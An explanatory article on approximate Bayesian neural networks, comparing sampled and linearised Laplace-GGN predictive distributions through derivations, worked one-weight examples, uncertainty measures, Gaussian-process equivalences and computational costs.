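# Sampled and linearised predictions from approximate Bayesian neural networks

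## What is an approximate Bayesian neural network, and how does it make predictions?

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers learned during training. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. A Bayesian network predicts by averaging over many settings of the weights, and settings count for more if they fit the training data better. How much their predictions differ for a new input is a measure of how little the training data determine the answer.

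Nobody can compute the exact distribution over the weights for a network of useful size, so practitioners use an approximation, often a Gaussian (a bell curve with one dimension per weight) centred on the weights of one trained network. A network with such an approximation is called an approximate Bayesian neural network.

The purpose of an approximate Bayesian neural network is to put error bars on its predictions. An ordinary classifier can assign 99% probability to a wrong answer when the input is unlike anything in its training data. Someone deciding which experiment to run next, or whether a doctor should look at a scan, needs some warning when a prediction is unreliable.

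### From weights to predictions

The network's output on input $x$ is $f(x,\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the list of all $P$ weights. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ are $N$ pairs of inputs and answers, $(x_n, y_n)$.

The likelihood, $p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)=\prod_n p(y_n\mid f(x_n,\theta))$, is the probability of the observed answers if $\theta$ were the right setting. In regression, where the answer is a number, the usual choice is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ around the network's output. In classification, a function called the softmax turns the raw outputs, or logits, into class probabilities. The prior, $p(\theta)$, is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data, typically a Gaussian centred on zero. Its inverse variance is the prior precision, and a larger value holds the weights closer to zero. Bayes' rule combines likelihood and prior into the posterior, the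 distribution over weights given the data:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(\theta)\,p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta),\qquad Z=\int p(\theta)\,p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,d\theta$$

The constant $Z$, which makes the posterior integrate to one, is the marginal likelihood, or evidence. A prediction for a new input $x^*$ then comes from the posterior predictive, which averages the network's predictions over the posterior:

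$$p(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y^*\mid f(x^*,\theta))\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta$$

Both integrals are over all the weights at once. They have no closed form because a network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next and applies nonlinear functions in between. They would have one if $f$ were linear in the weights and the noise and prior were Gaussian. Evaluating the integrals on a grid is also infeasible, since ten values per weight would require $10^{100}$ evaluations for even a tiny network of 100 weights. Titterington (2004), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks and Related Models*, grouped the alternatives into Gaussian approximations, simulation by Markov chain Monte Carlo, and variational approximations, and all three are still in use.

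### Standing in for the posterior

The cheapest option keeps a single point. The MAP estimate (for "maximum a posteriori") is the weight setting with the highest posterior density:

$$\theta_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\max_\theta\,\bigl(\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)\bigr)$$

The evidence does not depend on $\theta$, so it can be ignored when finding the MAP estimate. The remaining objective is the one used in ordinary regularised training, and with a Gaussian prior its second term is a penalty on large weights. Training a network with this penalty therefore gives an approximate MAP estimate. That estimate carries no information about which other weights would have done nearly as well.

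The Laplace approximation adds that information after training has finished. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, give the derivation in a few lines. Take the negative log posterior as the loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ and expand it to second order around $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$. The first-order term vanishes, because the slope at a minimum is zero. A quadratic remains, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian:

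$$q(\theta)=\mathcal{N}(\theta_{\text{MAP}},\Sigma),\qquad \Sigma=\Bigl[-\nabla^2_\theta\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\big|_{\theta=\theta_{\text{MAP}}}\Bigr]^{-1}$$

The matrix inside the brackets is the curvature of the loss. The Gaussian is narrower in directions where the loss rises more steeply, and in a direction where the data contribute no curvature, only the prior limits its width. The approximation uses only the curvature at one point, so it doesn't reflect the shape of the loss further away. The exact version also needs a lot of memory and computation. For a million weights, $\Sigma$ has $10^{12}$ entries, and the computation needed for the matrix inversion grows with the cube of the number of weights. Practical versions therefore simplify the curvature, usually starting from the generalised Gauss-Newton (GGN) matrix, which needs only first derivatives of the network.

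Variational inference turns the problem into a search. One picks a simple family of distributions and looks for the member $q$ closest to the posterior, where "closest" means the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions. That divergence contains the intractable evidence, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising a quantity that does not:

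$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(y_n\mid f(x_n,\theta))\bigr]-\text{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)$$

This is the evidence lower bound, named because it never exceeds the log of the marginal likelihood. Its first term is higher when weights drawn from $q$ fit the data, and its second penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior. Hinton and van Camp (1993) gave an early version in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They framed training as designing a short message in which a sender transmits the weights and then the network's remaining errors, and a receiver reconstructs the answers. Unlike the Laplace approximation, the method evaluates the real network at sampled weights during training, so spreading $q$ into regions that fit the data badly lowers the bound's first term.

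The common mean-field version treats all $P$ weights as independent, each with its own mean and variance. It needs only $2P$ numbers, but it can't represent correlations between weights. These correlations matter when the data form two clusters with a gap between them, because the network can only stay uncertain in the gap and still fit both clusters if a change in one weight comes with compensating changes in others. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a mean-field network on such data and got error bars about as narrow in the gap as on the clusters.

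Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the slow reference method. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the loss surface, gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for a while, and accepts or rejects its final position. Over a long enough run, the acceptance rule ensures that the accepted positions are draws from the true posterior, without assuming that the posterior is Gaussian. Neal's *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* grew partly out of a 1992 report that applied the method, then called hybrid Monte Carlo, to networks. Because it takes so much computation, researchers mostly run it on small problems to see what the true posterior looks like. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, drew 100,000 samples to map the posterior of a model with only two weights.

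### Two predictions from one Gaussian

Even with a Gaussian distribution over the weights, the predictive integral generally has no closed form, because it averages the output of a nonlinear network. There are two common ways to approximate it.

One is to draw weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_S$ from $q$, run the network once with each draw, and average. The result is the sampled predictive:

$$p_{\text{sampled}}(y^*\mid x^*)\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y^*\mid f(x^*,\theta_s)),\qquad \theta_s\sim q(\theta)$$

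The other is to replace the network with its first-order expansion in the weights. This uses the Jacobian, $J(x)$, which is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at input $x$, computed at the MAP estimate. The expansion adds a linear correction to the trained network's output:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta)=J(x)\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}})+f(x,\theta_{\text{MAP}})$$

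It is a straight line in the weights but as curved as ever in the input. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is itself Gaussian, so for regression the average has an exact formula, the linearised predictive:

$$p_{\text{lin}}(y^*\mid x^*)=\mathcal{N}\bigl(y^*;\;f(x^*,\theta_{\text{MAP}}),\;\sigma^2+J(x^*)\,\Sigma\,J(x^*)^{\top}\bigr)$$

The mean of the linearised predictive equals the trained network's output for any $\Sigma$, whereas the mean of the sampled predictive can be very different. In classification, linearisation gives a Gaussian over the logits. Averaging the softmax over this Gaussian requires either sampling, which takes little compute, or a further approximation.

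The sampled predictive makes one approximation, replacing the true posterior with a Gaussian. It also has sampling noise, but drawing more samples can make this arbitrarily small. The linearised predictive uses the same Gaussian and makes a second approximation by replacing the network with a simplified one, so on the face of it, it should do worse.

Linearised predictions are usually better than sampled ones. Foong and colleagues compared the two on standard regression datasets, using the Laplace approximation for the Gaussian, and linearisation did much better, which they called surprising. They left the sampled predictions out of the plot of their one-dimensional example because the error bars would have filled it. The sampled predictions underfit, meaning that they fit the training data clearly worse than the MAP network at the centre of the Gaussian. The MAP network itself fit well,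 but averaging over nearby networks made the predictions worse. Linearisation also had problems in the same experiments when the networks used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The variance in the linearised formula has two parts. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is aleatoric uncertainty, the scatter in the answers themselves, which would remain even if we knew the best weights exactly. The term $J\Sigma J^{\top}$ is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the weights and would shrink with more data of the right sort. In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and LeCun made much the same distinction in the early 1990s, between limits in the quality of the training data and limits in their quantity. They noted that even noise-free data can leave the output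 uncertain if there are too few examples to determine the weights.

Sampling splits the variance in the same way, with the spread of $f(x^*,\theta_s)$ across draws as the epistemic part. If the Gaussian gives probability to weights that predict badly, this spread grows, and a user will attribute the extra uncertainty to a lack of data when the approximation causes it.

In classification, the two kinds of uncertainty are easier to confuse. If the averaged prediction is 50% cat and 50% dog, every sampled network may have given 50–50 because the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell, or half the networks may have predicted cat with near certainty and the other half dog. The average is the same in both cases, so only the disagreement between the networks distinguishes them.

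### Scoring a prediction

Three measures come up again and again. The negative log likelihood (NLL) is the average penalty for the probability that the model gave to the true answer:

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{N_{\text{test}}}\sum_{n}\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\mathcal{D})$$

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) is better. Giving the true class a probability of 0.9 yields an NLL of about 0.1, while giving it 0.01 yields about 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. For a Gaussian prediction with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the NLL of one point $y$ is $\tfrac12\log(2\pi s^2)+(y-m)^2/2s^2$. A shifted mean raises the second term, and needless variance raises the first. For example, doubling $s$ when the mean is exactly right adds about 0.69. Sampling can cause both problems, and a single NLL figure does not separate their effects.

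Expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with observed accuracy. One sorts the test predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N_{\text{test}}}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 80%, that bin has a gap of ten percentage points. A well-known limitation of ECE is that uninformative predictions can score well. With ten equally common classes, a model that gives each class 10% on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish between the classes. A badly underfitting model can approach this state, so a low ECE means little without the accuracy or NLL.

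The third measure uses out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data, such as photographs of clothing shown to a digit classifier. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance, and 1 means they separate the two groups perfectly. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it.

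The choice of test points matters as much as the choice of measure. Most benchmarks pick test points at random from the full dataset, so nearly every one has training points close by. Foong and colleagues sorted each dataset along one input dimension at a time and held out the middle third for testing, so the model had to predict across a gap. Methods that performed adequately on random splits could fail badly on these gap splits.

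### A short history

First-order error bars date from the early years of the field. Denker and LeCun computed the variance of an output from its gradients and the curvature of the loss, ignoring correlations between weights. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, put error bars on weights and outputs within a full Bayesian framework that also used the evidence to compare models, and the linearised Laplace method is usually credited to MacKay. In 2001 Neil Lawrence reported in his doctoral thesis that predictions sampled from the Laplace posterior without linearisation fit badly. Allingham, Antoran and Fortuin (2023) use Lawrence's figure to show this in their lecture slides, *Linearised neural networks*. Interest revived around 2018, when Ritter, Botev and Barber scaled the Laplace approximation to larger networks with a compressed form of the curvature.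 They predicted by sampling and had to take extra steps against underfitting. A year later, Foong and colleagues returned to linearisation for small regression networks, and Immer and colleagues extended it to classification and offered an explanation of why it works. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, still described the Laplace approximation as less popular than variational methods or ensembles (groups of separately trained networks), and they released a software library to encourage its use. The newer laplax package from Weber and colleagues lets the user choose between sampled and linearised predictions with a single setting.

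## How does linearising the network turn it into a regression that can be solved?

The Laplace approximation uses the curvature of the loss at the MAP estimate, and most software computes a simplified version of it, the GGN matrix. Using the GGN matrix amounts to replacing the network with its first-order expansion in the weights. The problem then becomes a regression on fixed features, which standard formulas can solve.

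### Where the GGN matrix comes from

Take one training pair $(x,y)$ and a network with $C$ outputs. The log-likelihood of the pair depends on the weights only through the outputs $f(x,\theta)$, so the chain rule lets us differentiate in two stages. The first stage involves only the outputs, and two quantities summarise it:

$$r=\nabla_f\log p(y\mid f),\qquad \Lambda=-\nabla^2_{ff}\log p(y\mid f)$$

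Immer (2020), in *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks*, lists $r$, usually called the residual, and $\Lambda$ for the common likelihoods. With Gaussian noise, $r=(y-f)/\sigma^2$ and $\Lambda=1/\sigma^2$. For a yes-or-no label with predicted probability $p$, $r=y-p$ and $\Lambda=p(1-p)$. For a softmax over several classes, $r=y-p$, with $p$ now a vector, and $\Lambda=\text{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. In classification, $r$ is the gap between label and prediction, and $\Lambda$ is the variance of the label under the model.

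The second stage brings in the weights. The gradient of the log-likelihood is $J(x)^\top r$, and differentiating once more gives two terms:

$$\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\log p(y\mid f(x,\theta))=\sum_{c=1}^{C} r_c\,\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}f_c(x,\theta)\;-\;J(x)^\top\Lambda\,J(x)$$

The problems come from the first term, which contains the network's second derivatives, weighted by the residuals. Each training pair contributes $C$ matrices of size $P\times P$, and for ReLU networks these second derivatives do not exist everywhere. The term can also make the total curvature negative in some directions, and the inverse of that curvature is then not a valid covariance.

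The GGN approximation drops this term. Summing what remains over the data and adding the prior precision, written $\delta$, gives the inverse covariance of what the literature calls the Laplace-GGN posterior:

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\sum_{n=1}^N J(x_n)^\top\Lambda_n J(x_n)+\delta I$$

No direction has negative curvature in this sum, and $\delta I$ makes it invertible.

The approximation is exact if every residual is zero or if the network is linear in its weights. Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019) rely on the first condition in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, arguing that a network that fits well has residuals near zero. Immer and colleagues find this justification weak, because a network that predicts its training data perfectly has probably overfitted.

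A network with one weight shows how much the dropped term can matter. Let $f(x,w)=\tanh(wx)$, with noise variance 0.1, prior precision 1 and a single training point at $x=1$, $y=1$. The prior stops the weight from growing until the fit is perfect, and the MAP estimate is $w=1.00$. At that point the Jacobian is 0.42 and the residual is 2.38 (the gap of 0.24 between the target and the prediction, divided by the noise variance). The full curvature is 4.29 and the GGN value is 2.76, so the GGN posterior has a variance of 0.36, compared with 0.23 for the exact Laplace posterior. Immer and colleagues also got a wider posterior from the GGN than from the full curvature in their example with two weights. With residuals of the opposite sign, the GGN posterior would be narrower.

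### The same matrix from a linearised network

The linearised network, $f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta)$, meets the second condition for exactness, linearity in the weights. Its second derivatives in the weights are zero, so its exact curvature contains only the Jacobian term. At $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ it has the same outputs and Jacobian as the original network, and hence the same $r$ and $\Lambda$, so its exact curvature there equals the original network's GGN matrix. Fitting a Gaussian with the GGN therefore means fitting it to the linearised network. Immer and colleagues base their case for predicting with the linearised network on this equivalence.

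In the one-weight example, the linearised network is

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w)=\tanh(x)+x\,(1-\tanh^2 x)\,(w-1)$$

This function is linear in $w$ but still curved in $x$. The Jacobian, which multiplies $w-1$, is 0.39 at $x=0.5$, 0.42 at $x=1$ and 0.14 at $x=2$. These values are computed from the trained network and serve as fixed features of the input, like $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ in polynomial regression.

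Statisticians use the name generalised linear model (GLM) for a linear function of unknown weights that passes through a fixed function, such as the sigmoid or softmax, to give the expected answer. The linearised network with its original likelihood fits this description. Averaging its predictions over the Gaussian gives the GLM predictive:

$$p_{\text{GLM}}(y^*\mid x^*)=\int p\bigl(y^*\mid f_{\text{lin}}(x^*,\theta)\bigr)\,\mathcal{N}(\theta;\theta_{\text{MAP}},\Sigma)\,d\theta$$

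The linear model is also easier to train, because its loss is convex and has a single minimum. In practice, training the network stops near the MAP estimate without reaching it, so Immer and colleagues also tried linearising the network where training had stopped and completing the inference in the linear model, which they call refinement. Every update needs the Jacobians of the training inputs, so they used refinement only on small datasets.

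For regression, this integral gives the linearised predictive in closed form, with mean $f(x^*,\theta_{\text{MAP}})$ and variance $\sigma^2+J(x^*)\Sigma J(x^*)^\top$. In the one-weight example, the variance is 0.156 at $x=0.5$ and 0.107 at $x=2$. The prediction at $x=2$ is more certain, even though it is further from the only training point, because the tanh is nearly flat there and changing $w$ barely changes the output. The variance depends on $x^*$ only through the Jacobian, so it need not grow with distance from the data.

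### From Gaussian logits to class probabilities

In classification, the Gaussian over the logits has mean $f(x^*,\theta_{\text{MAP}})$ and covariance $J\Sigma J^\top$. The direct way to get class probabilities from it is to sample logit vectors, apply the softmax to each and average the results.

With two classes and a single logit, there is also a well-known formula that needs no sampling. Let the logit $a$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and let $s(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ be the sigmoid. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the formula step by step, replacing the sigmoid with the probit function $\Phi$, a similar curve that is easier to average. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

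The two curves need the same slope at zero, where the predicted class changes. The sigmoid has slope $1/4$ there and $\Phi(\lambda a)$ has slope $\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so $\lambda=\sqrt{\pi/8}\approx 0.63$. Now $\Phi(\lambda a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$ is below $\lambda a$. Averaging over $a$ gives the probability that $Z-\lambda a$ is negative. This difference is Gaussian with mean $-\lambda\mu$ and variance $1+\lambda^2 v$, so the average is $\Phi\bigl(\lambda\mu/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2v}\bigr)$. Swapping the sigmoid back in gives the probit formula:

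$$\int s(a)\,\mathcal{N}(a;\mu,v)\,da\;\approx\;s\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

The last swap is optional, since computers evaluate $\Phi$ easily. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) reports that the swap improves the approximation in practice, perhaps because the sigmoid has thicker tails than the probit.

A logit of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. If its variance is 4, the formula gives 0.78, and if its variance is 25, it gives 0.65. The formula divides $\mu$ by a number that is never below one, so uncertainty about the logit always moves the probability towards one half but never past it. The exact average also stays on the same side of one half, because the sigmoid is symmetric about zero. A binary classifier with linearised predictions therefore makes the same decisions as the MAP network, with less confidence.

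For more than two classes, a common extension divides each logit by its own factor, $\sqrt{1+\pi v_c/8}$, where $v_c$ is that logit's variance, and then applies the softmax. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this version for fine-tuned language models. Unlike the binary version, it can change the predicted class. Suppose the top two logits are 2.0 with variance 10 and 1.8 with variance near zero. The first shrinks to 0.90 and the second stays at 1.8, so the second class is now predicted. The extension also ignores covariances between logits, which sampling keeps. Another shortcut, the Laplace bridge, converts the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over whole sets of class probabilities. Daxberger and colleagues point out that its advantage is giving the user a spread of possible probabilities as well as their average.

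### Ordinary regression on made-up targets

The GLM still has a sigmoid or softmax in its likelihood, so exact inference in it remains out of reach for classification. Khan and colleagues found that the Laplace-GGN posterior is nonetheless the exact posterior of an ordinary Bayesian linear regression, provided that the targets are changed. For each training input, define a pseudo-target

$$\tilde y_n=J(x_n)\,\theta_{\text{MAP}}+\Lambda_n^{-1}r_n$$

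and suppose that it comes from the linear model

$$\tilde y_n=J(x_n)\,\theta+\varepsilon_n,\qquad \varepsilon_n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\Lambda_n^{-1}),\qquad \theta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\delta^{-1}I)$$

The Jacobians are the features, and each point has its own noise level. The standard formulas for Bayesian linear regression give the posterior precision as $\sum_n J_n^\top\Lambda_nJ_n+\delta I$, which is exactly the Laplace-GGN precision $\Sigma^{-1}$. They give the posterior mean as

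$$\Sigma\sum_n J_n^\top\Lambda_n\tilde y_n=\Sigma\Bigl(\sum_n J_n^\top\Lambda_nJ_n\,\theta_{\text{MAP}}+\sum_n J_n^\top r_n\Bigr)$$

The gradient of the log posterior is zero at the MAP estimate, so $\sum_n J_n^\top r_n=\delta\,\theta_{\text{MAP}}$. Substituting this turns the bracket into $\Sigma^{-1}\theta_{\text{MAP}}$, so the mean is $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$. The two Gaussians are the same because their means and covariances match.

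We can check this on the one-weight network, where the pseudo-target is $0.42\times1+0.1\times2.38=0.658$. Regressing this value on the feature 0.42, with noise variance 0.1 and prior precision 1, gives a posterior precision of 2.76 and a posterior mean of 1.00, as before.

The proof needs an invertible $\Lambda_n$, and Khan and colleagues assume a loss that is strictly convex in the outputs. The softmax loss over $C$ free logits is convex but not strictly convex, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. Fixing one logit at zero makes it strictly convex.

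In classification, a training point with predicted probability 0.5 has noise variance $1/0.25=4$, while one with predicted probability 0.99 has noise variance of about 101. Points that the network classifies confidently therefore barely narrow the Gaussian posterior, and most of the narrowing comes from points near the decision boundary.

This regression predicts pseudo-targets, and a user wants labels. Khan and colleagues recover labels by inverting the definition of $\tilde y$ at the test input. For a binary label with MAP probability $p$, the result is

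$$y^*\mid x^*\sim\mathcal{N}\bigl(p,\;\Lambda+\Lambda^2\,J\Sigma J^\top\bigr),\qquad \Lambda=p(1-p)$$

Immer's thesis calls this the Bayesian linear regression (BLR) predictive. It uses the same Gaussian over the weights as the GLM predictive, but linearises at a different point. The GLM predictive linearises the network's logits, then applies the sigmoid and keeps the original likelihood. The BLR predictive linearises after the sigmoid, so the probability itself becomes a linear function of the weights, and it replaces the likelihood with a Gaussian of matching mean and variance. The BLR predictive therefore has a closed form and needs no sampling. The two predictives are the same when the noise is Gaussian. For other likelihoods, Immer ranks the GLM predictive first and the BLR predictive second, because the BLR predictive changes the likelihood.

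The difference can be large. For a logit with mean 2 and variance 4, the BLR predictive has mean 0.88 and standard deviation 0.39, so one standard deviation above the mean is 1.27, an impossible value for a label that is 0 or 1. The uncertainty in the logit affects only the predictive variance and does not move the mean towards one half. Its effect on the variance can also be very small. For an input with MAP probability 0.999 and a logit variance of 100, the probit formula lowers the probability to 0.75, but the BLR variance is only about 0.0011 because the factor $\Lambda^2$ is about one in a million.

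The same factor affects how to interpret the two terms of the BLR variance. Khan and colleagues treat $\Lambda$ as label noise and the other term as model uncertainty. For an image classifier with 68% accuracy, they found that the model uncertainty was much smaller than the label noise and concluded that the network was not flexible enough. In the binary case, however, the ratio of model uncertainty to label noise is $\Lambda v$, where $v=J\Sigma J^\top$ is the logit variance, and $\Lambda$ is at most $1/4$. The model uncertainty is therefore smaller whenever $v$ is below 4, however noisy the labels are.

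### The same model as a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel, $k(x,x')$, specifies the covariance between the values at two inputs. The linearised network is a Gaussian process automatically, because its outputs are linear in Gaussian weights. Under the prior $\mathcal{N}(0,\delta^{-1}I)$, its mean function is $f(x,\theta_{\text{MAP}})-J(x)\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ and its kernel is

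$$k(x,x')=\delta^{-1}J(x)J(x')^\top$$

The outputs at two inputs have a large covariance if the same changes in the weights move both outputs together. Up to the factor $\delta^{-1}$, this covariance is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018 to study how very wide networks train. Here the kernel is computed at the trained weights of a network of ordinary size. Khan and colleagues plotted it for 300 images of handwritten digits and found that images of the same digit were visibly correlated.

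Conditioning this process on the training data gives the same predictions as before, with the variance in a different form. For a single output,

$$J(x^*)\Sigma J(x^*)^\top=K_{**}-K_{*N}\bigl(K_{NN}+\Lambda_{NN}^{-1}\bigr)^{-1}K_{N*}$$

where $K_{**}=k(x^*,x^*)$, $K_{*N}$ holds the kernel values between the test input and the $N$ training inputs ($K_{N*}$ is its transpose), $K_{NN}$ holds those among the training inputs, and $\Lambda_{NN}$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\Lambda_n$. The first term on the right is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. Deng, Zhou and Zhu (2022), in *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, derive this form with the Woodbury identity, a rule that trades the inverse of a $P\times P$ matrix for the inverse of one with a row for each training output. In the one-weight example at $x=2$, the prior variance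 is 0.0200 and the reduction is 0.0127. The remainder, 0.0072, equals $J\Sigma J^\top$ computed from the weights.

Khan and colleagues and Immer's thesis also extend the regression and Gaussian process forms to variational posteriors.

### What the computation costs

Every version needs Jacobians. Standard backpropagation gives the gradient of one output at a time, so a network with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 backward passes for each input. Storage is often the bigger constraint. For a million weights, ten classes and 50,000 training inputs, the Jacobians contain $5\times10^{11}$ numbers, about two terabytes at four bytes each. Programs therefore compute the Jacobians when needed and discard them, or build the curvature without forming them.

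The next demanding step is the inversion, where the amount of computation depends on whether one works with weights or functions. With $P$ weights, inverting the full posterior precision takes on the order of $P^3$ operations. The Gaussian process form takes on the order of $N^3C^3$, or $CN^3$ if one treats the $C$ outputs as independent. A large network trained on a few hundred examples therefore requires much less computation as a Gaussian process. When both $P$ and $N$ are large, neither exact form is feasible. The table lists the usual alternatives, with computational requirements from Immer and colleagues, where $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs of a fully connected layer.

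| Form | Numbers stored | Inversion cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GGN | $P^2$ | $P^3$ | Nothing, but the limit is about $10^4$ weights |
| Diagonal GGN | $P$ | $P$ | All correlations between weights |
| KFAC | $D_{\text{in}}^2+D_{\text{out}}^2$ per layer | $D_{\text{in}}^3+D_{\text{out}}^3$ per layer | Correlations between layers, some accuracy within them |
| Gaussian process, all data | $N^2$ per class | $N^3$ per class | Prior correlations between classes |
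| Gaussian process, $M$ points | $M^2$ per class | $M^3$ per class | Also the information in the other $N-M$ points |

KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) is the usual choice for larger networks. It treats each layer separately and writes the layer's GGN block as a Kronecker product, a large matrix formed by multiplying each entry of one small matrix by the whole of another. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a full block of $10^{12}$ entries, but the two factors together have only two million. The factorisation is exact for a single training point, but for the whole dataset KFAC replaces a sum of products with a product of sums, which adds cross-terms that do not belong. Immer and colleagues call this step "quite crude", but they use it for all their larger weight-based experiments because the diagonal version performs worse.

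The subset-of-data method keeps only $M$ randomly chosen training points. Fewer points reduce the prior variance by less, so the error bars are too wide. Immer and colleagues compensate by increasing the prior precision by a factor of roughly $N/M$. They found that 50 points were enough to improve on the MAP network and that adding more always helped, and they used 3,200 for image classification. Deng and colleagues object that choosing subsets randomly and treating classes as independent have no clear theoretical justification. Their alternative uses a sample of training points to find the kernel's $K$ most important directions and describes each input by $K$ numbers per class. The matrix to invert is then only $K\times K$, which takes little compute for $K$ below about 100, and the method runs on networks as large as vision transformers.

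Once the posterior has been computed, the linearised predictive can need fewer operations than the sampled one. With a full covariance matrix, each draw of the weights takes about $P^2$ operations, and the sampled predictive needs $S$ draws. The linearised predictive converts the Gaussian over weights into a Gaussian over $C$ outputs once, which takes about $CP^2$ operations, and drawing from that Gaussian adds almost none. It therefore needs fewer operations when the number of draws exceeds the number of classes.

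The option that needs the least computation is to put the Gaussian over only the last layer's weights and fix the others at their MAP values. Daxberger and colleagues make this the default in their software. The outputs are already linear in the last layer's weights, so the GGN matrix equals the true curvature and linearising the network doesn't change it. Sampled and linearised predictions therefore agree, apart from sampling noise.

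## How can sampled weights shift the mean and inflate the variance?

When weights in earlier layers are uncertain too, sampled and linearised predictions can differ, because weights in different layers multiply each other and make the output nonlinear in the weights. The average of a nonlinear function over a Gaussian generally differs from its value at the Gaussian's mean. The second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which linearisation drops, gives a first estimate of this difference.

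### Adding the second-order term

Let $\Delta=\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}}$, let $f^*$ be the MAP network's output at some input, and let $H$ be the $P\times P$ matrix of that output's second derivatives in the weights. To second order,

$$f(\theta)\approx f^*+J\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

Under the approximate posterior, $\Delta$ has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, so the linear term averages to zero. The average of $\Delta_i\Delta_j$ is $\Sigma_{ij}$, so the quadratic term averages to $\tfrac12\sum_{ij}H_{ij}\Sigma_{ij}$, which equals half the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $H\Sigma$. The two terms are uncorrelated, because their product is cubic in $\Delta$ and odd powers of a zero-mean Gaussian average to zero. Their variances therefore add:

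$$\text{mean}=f^*+\tfrac12\,\text{tr}(H\Sigma),\qquad \text{variance}=J\Sigma J^\top+\tfrac12\,\text{tr}\bigl((H\Sigma)^2\bigr)$$

*Improving the Linearized Laplace Approximation via Quadratic Approximations* (Jiménez, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) gives the same pair of formulas. The linearised predictive keeps only $f^*$ in the mean and $J\Sigma J^\top$ in the variance. Observation noise adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance of both the sampled and linearised predictives, but the figures below leave it out.

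Suppose that along one direction in weight space the output has slope $j$ and curvature $h$, and the posterior has standard deviation $s$. Sampling then shifts the mean by $\tfrac12hs^2$ and gives a variance of $j^2s^2+\tfrac12h^2s^4$. Doubling $s$ multiplies the shift and the linear part of the variance by four, but the curvature part by sixteen. The terms in $h$ are therefore large in directions where the output is strongly curved and the posterior is wide. They don't depend on $j$, so a direction with $j=0$ has no effect on the linearised prediction but can still badly distort the sampled one.

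The posterior is usually widest in directions that only the prior constrains, where its variance is $1/\delta$. Roy, Miani and colleagues base a general theory of underfitting on these directions in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024).

A large network has many weight directions, and their small contributions add up. Suppose that $hs^2=0.1$ in each of 1,000 independent directions. If the output curves upwards along all of them, the mean shifts by 50 and the curvature adds 5 to the variance. If it curves upwards along half and downwards along the other half, the shifts cancel, but the curvature still adds 5 to the variance.

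These formulas are exact only for a quadratic function. In general the third derivative $g$ adds a term $jgs^4$ to the variance. This term is of the same order as the curvature part and can be negative. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, give the example of $\sin(X)$, where $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero. The sine has no curvature at zero, so the linear and quadratic formulas both give the output the same variance as $X$, which can be arbitrarily large. The true variance of the output never exceeds one half, so linearised error bars can be too wide as well as too narrow.

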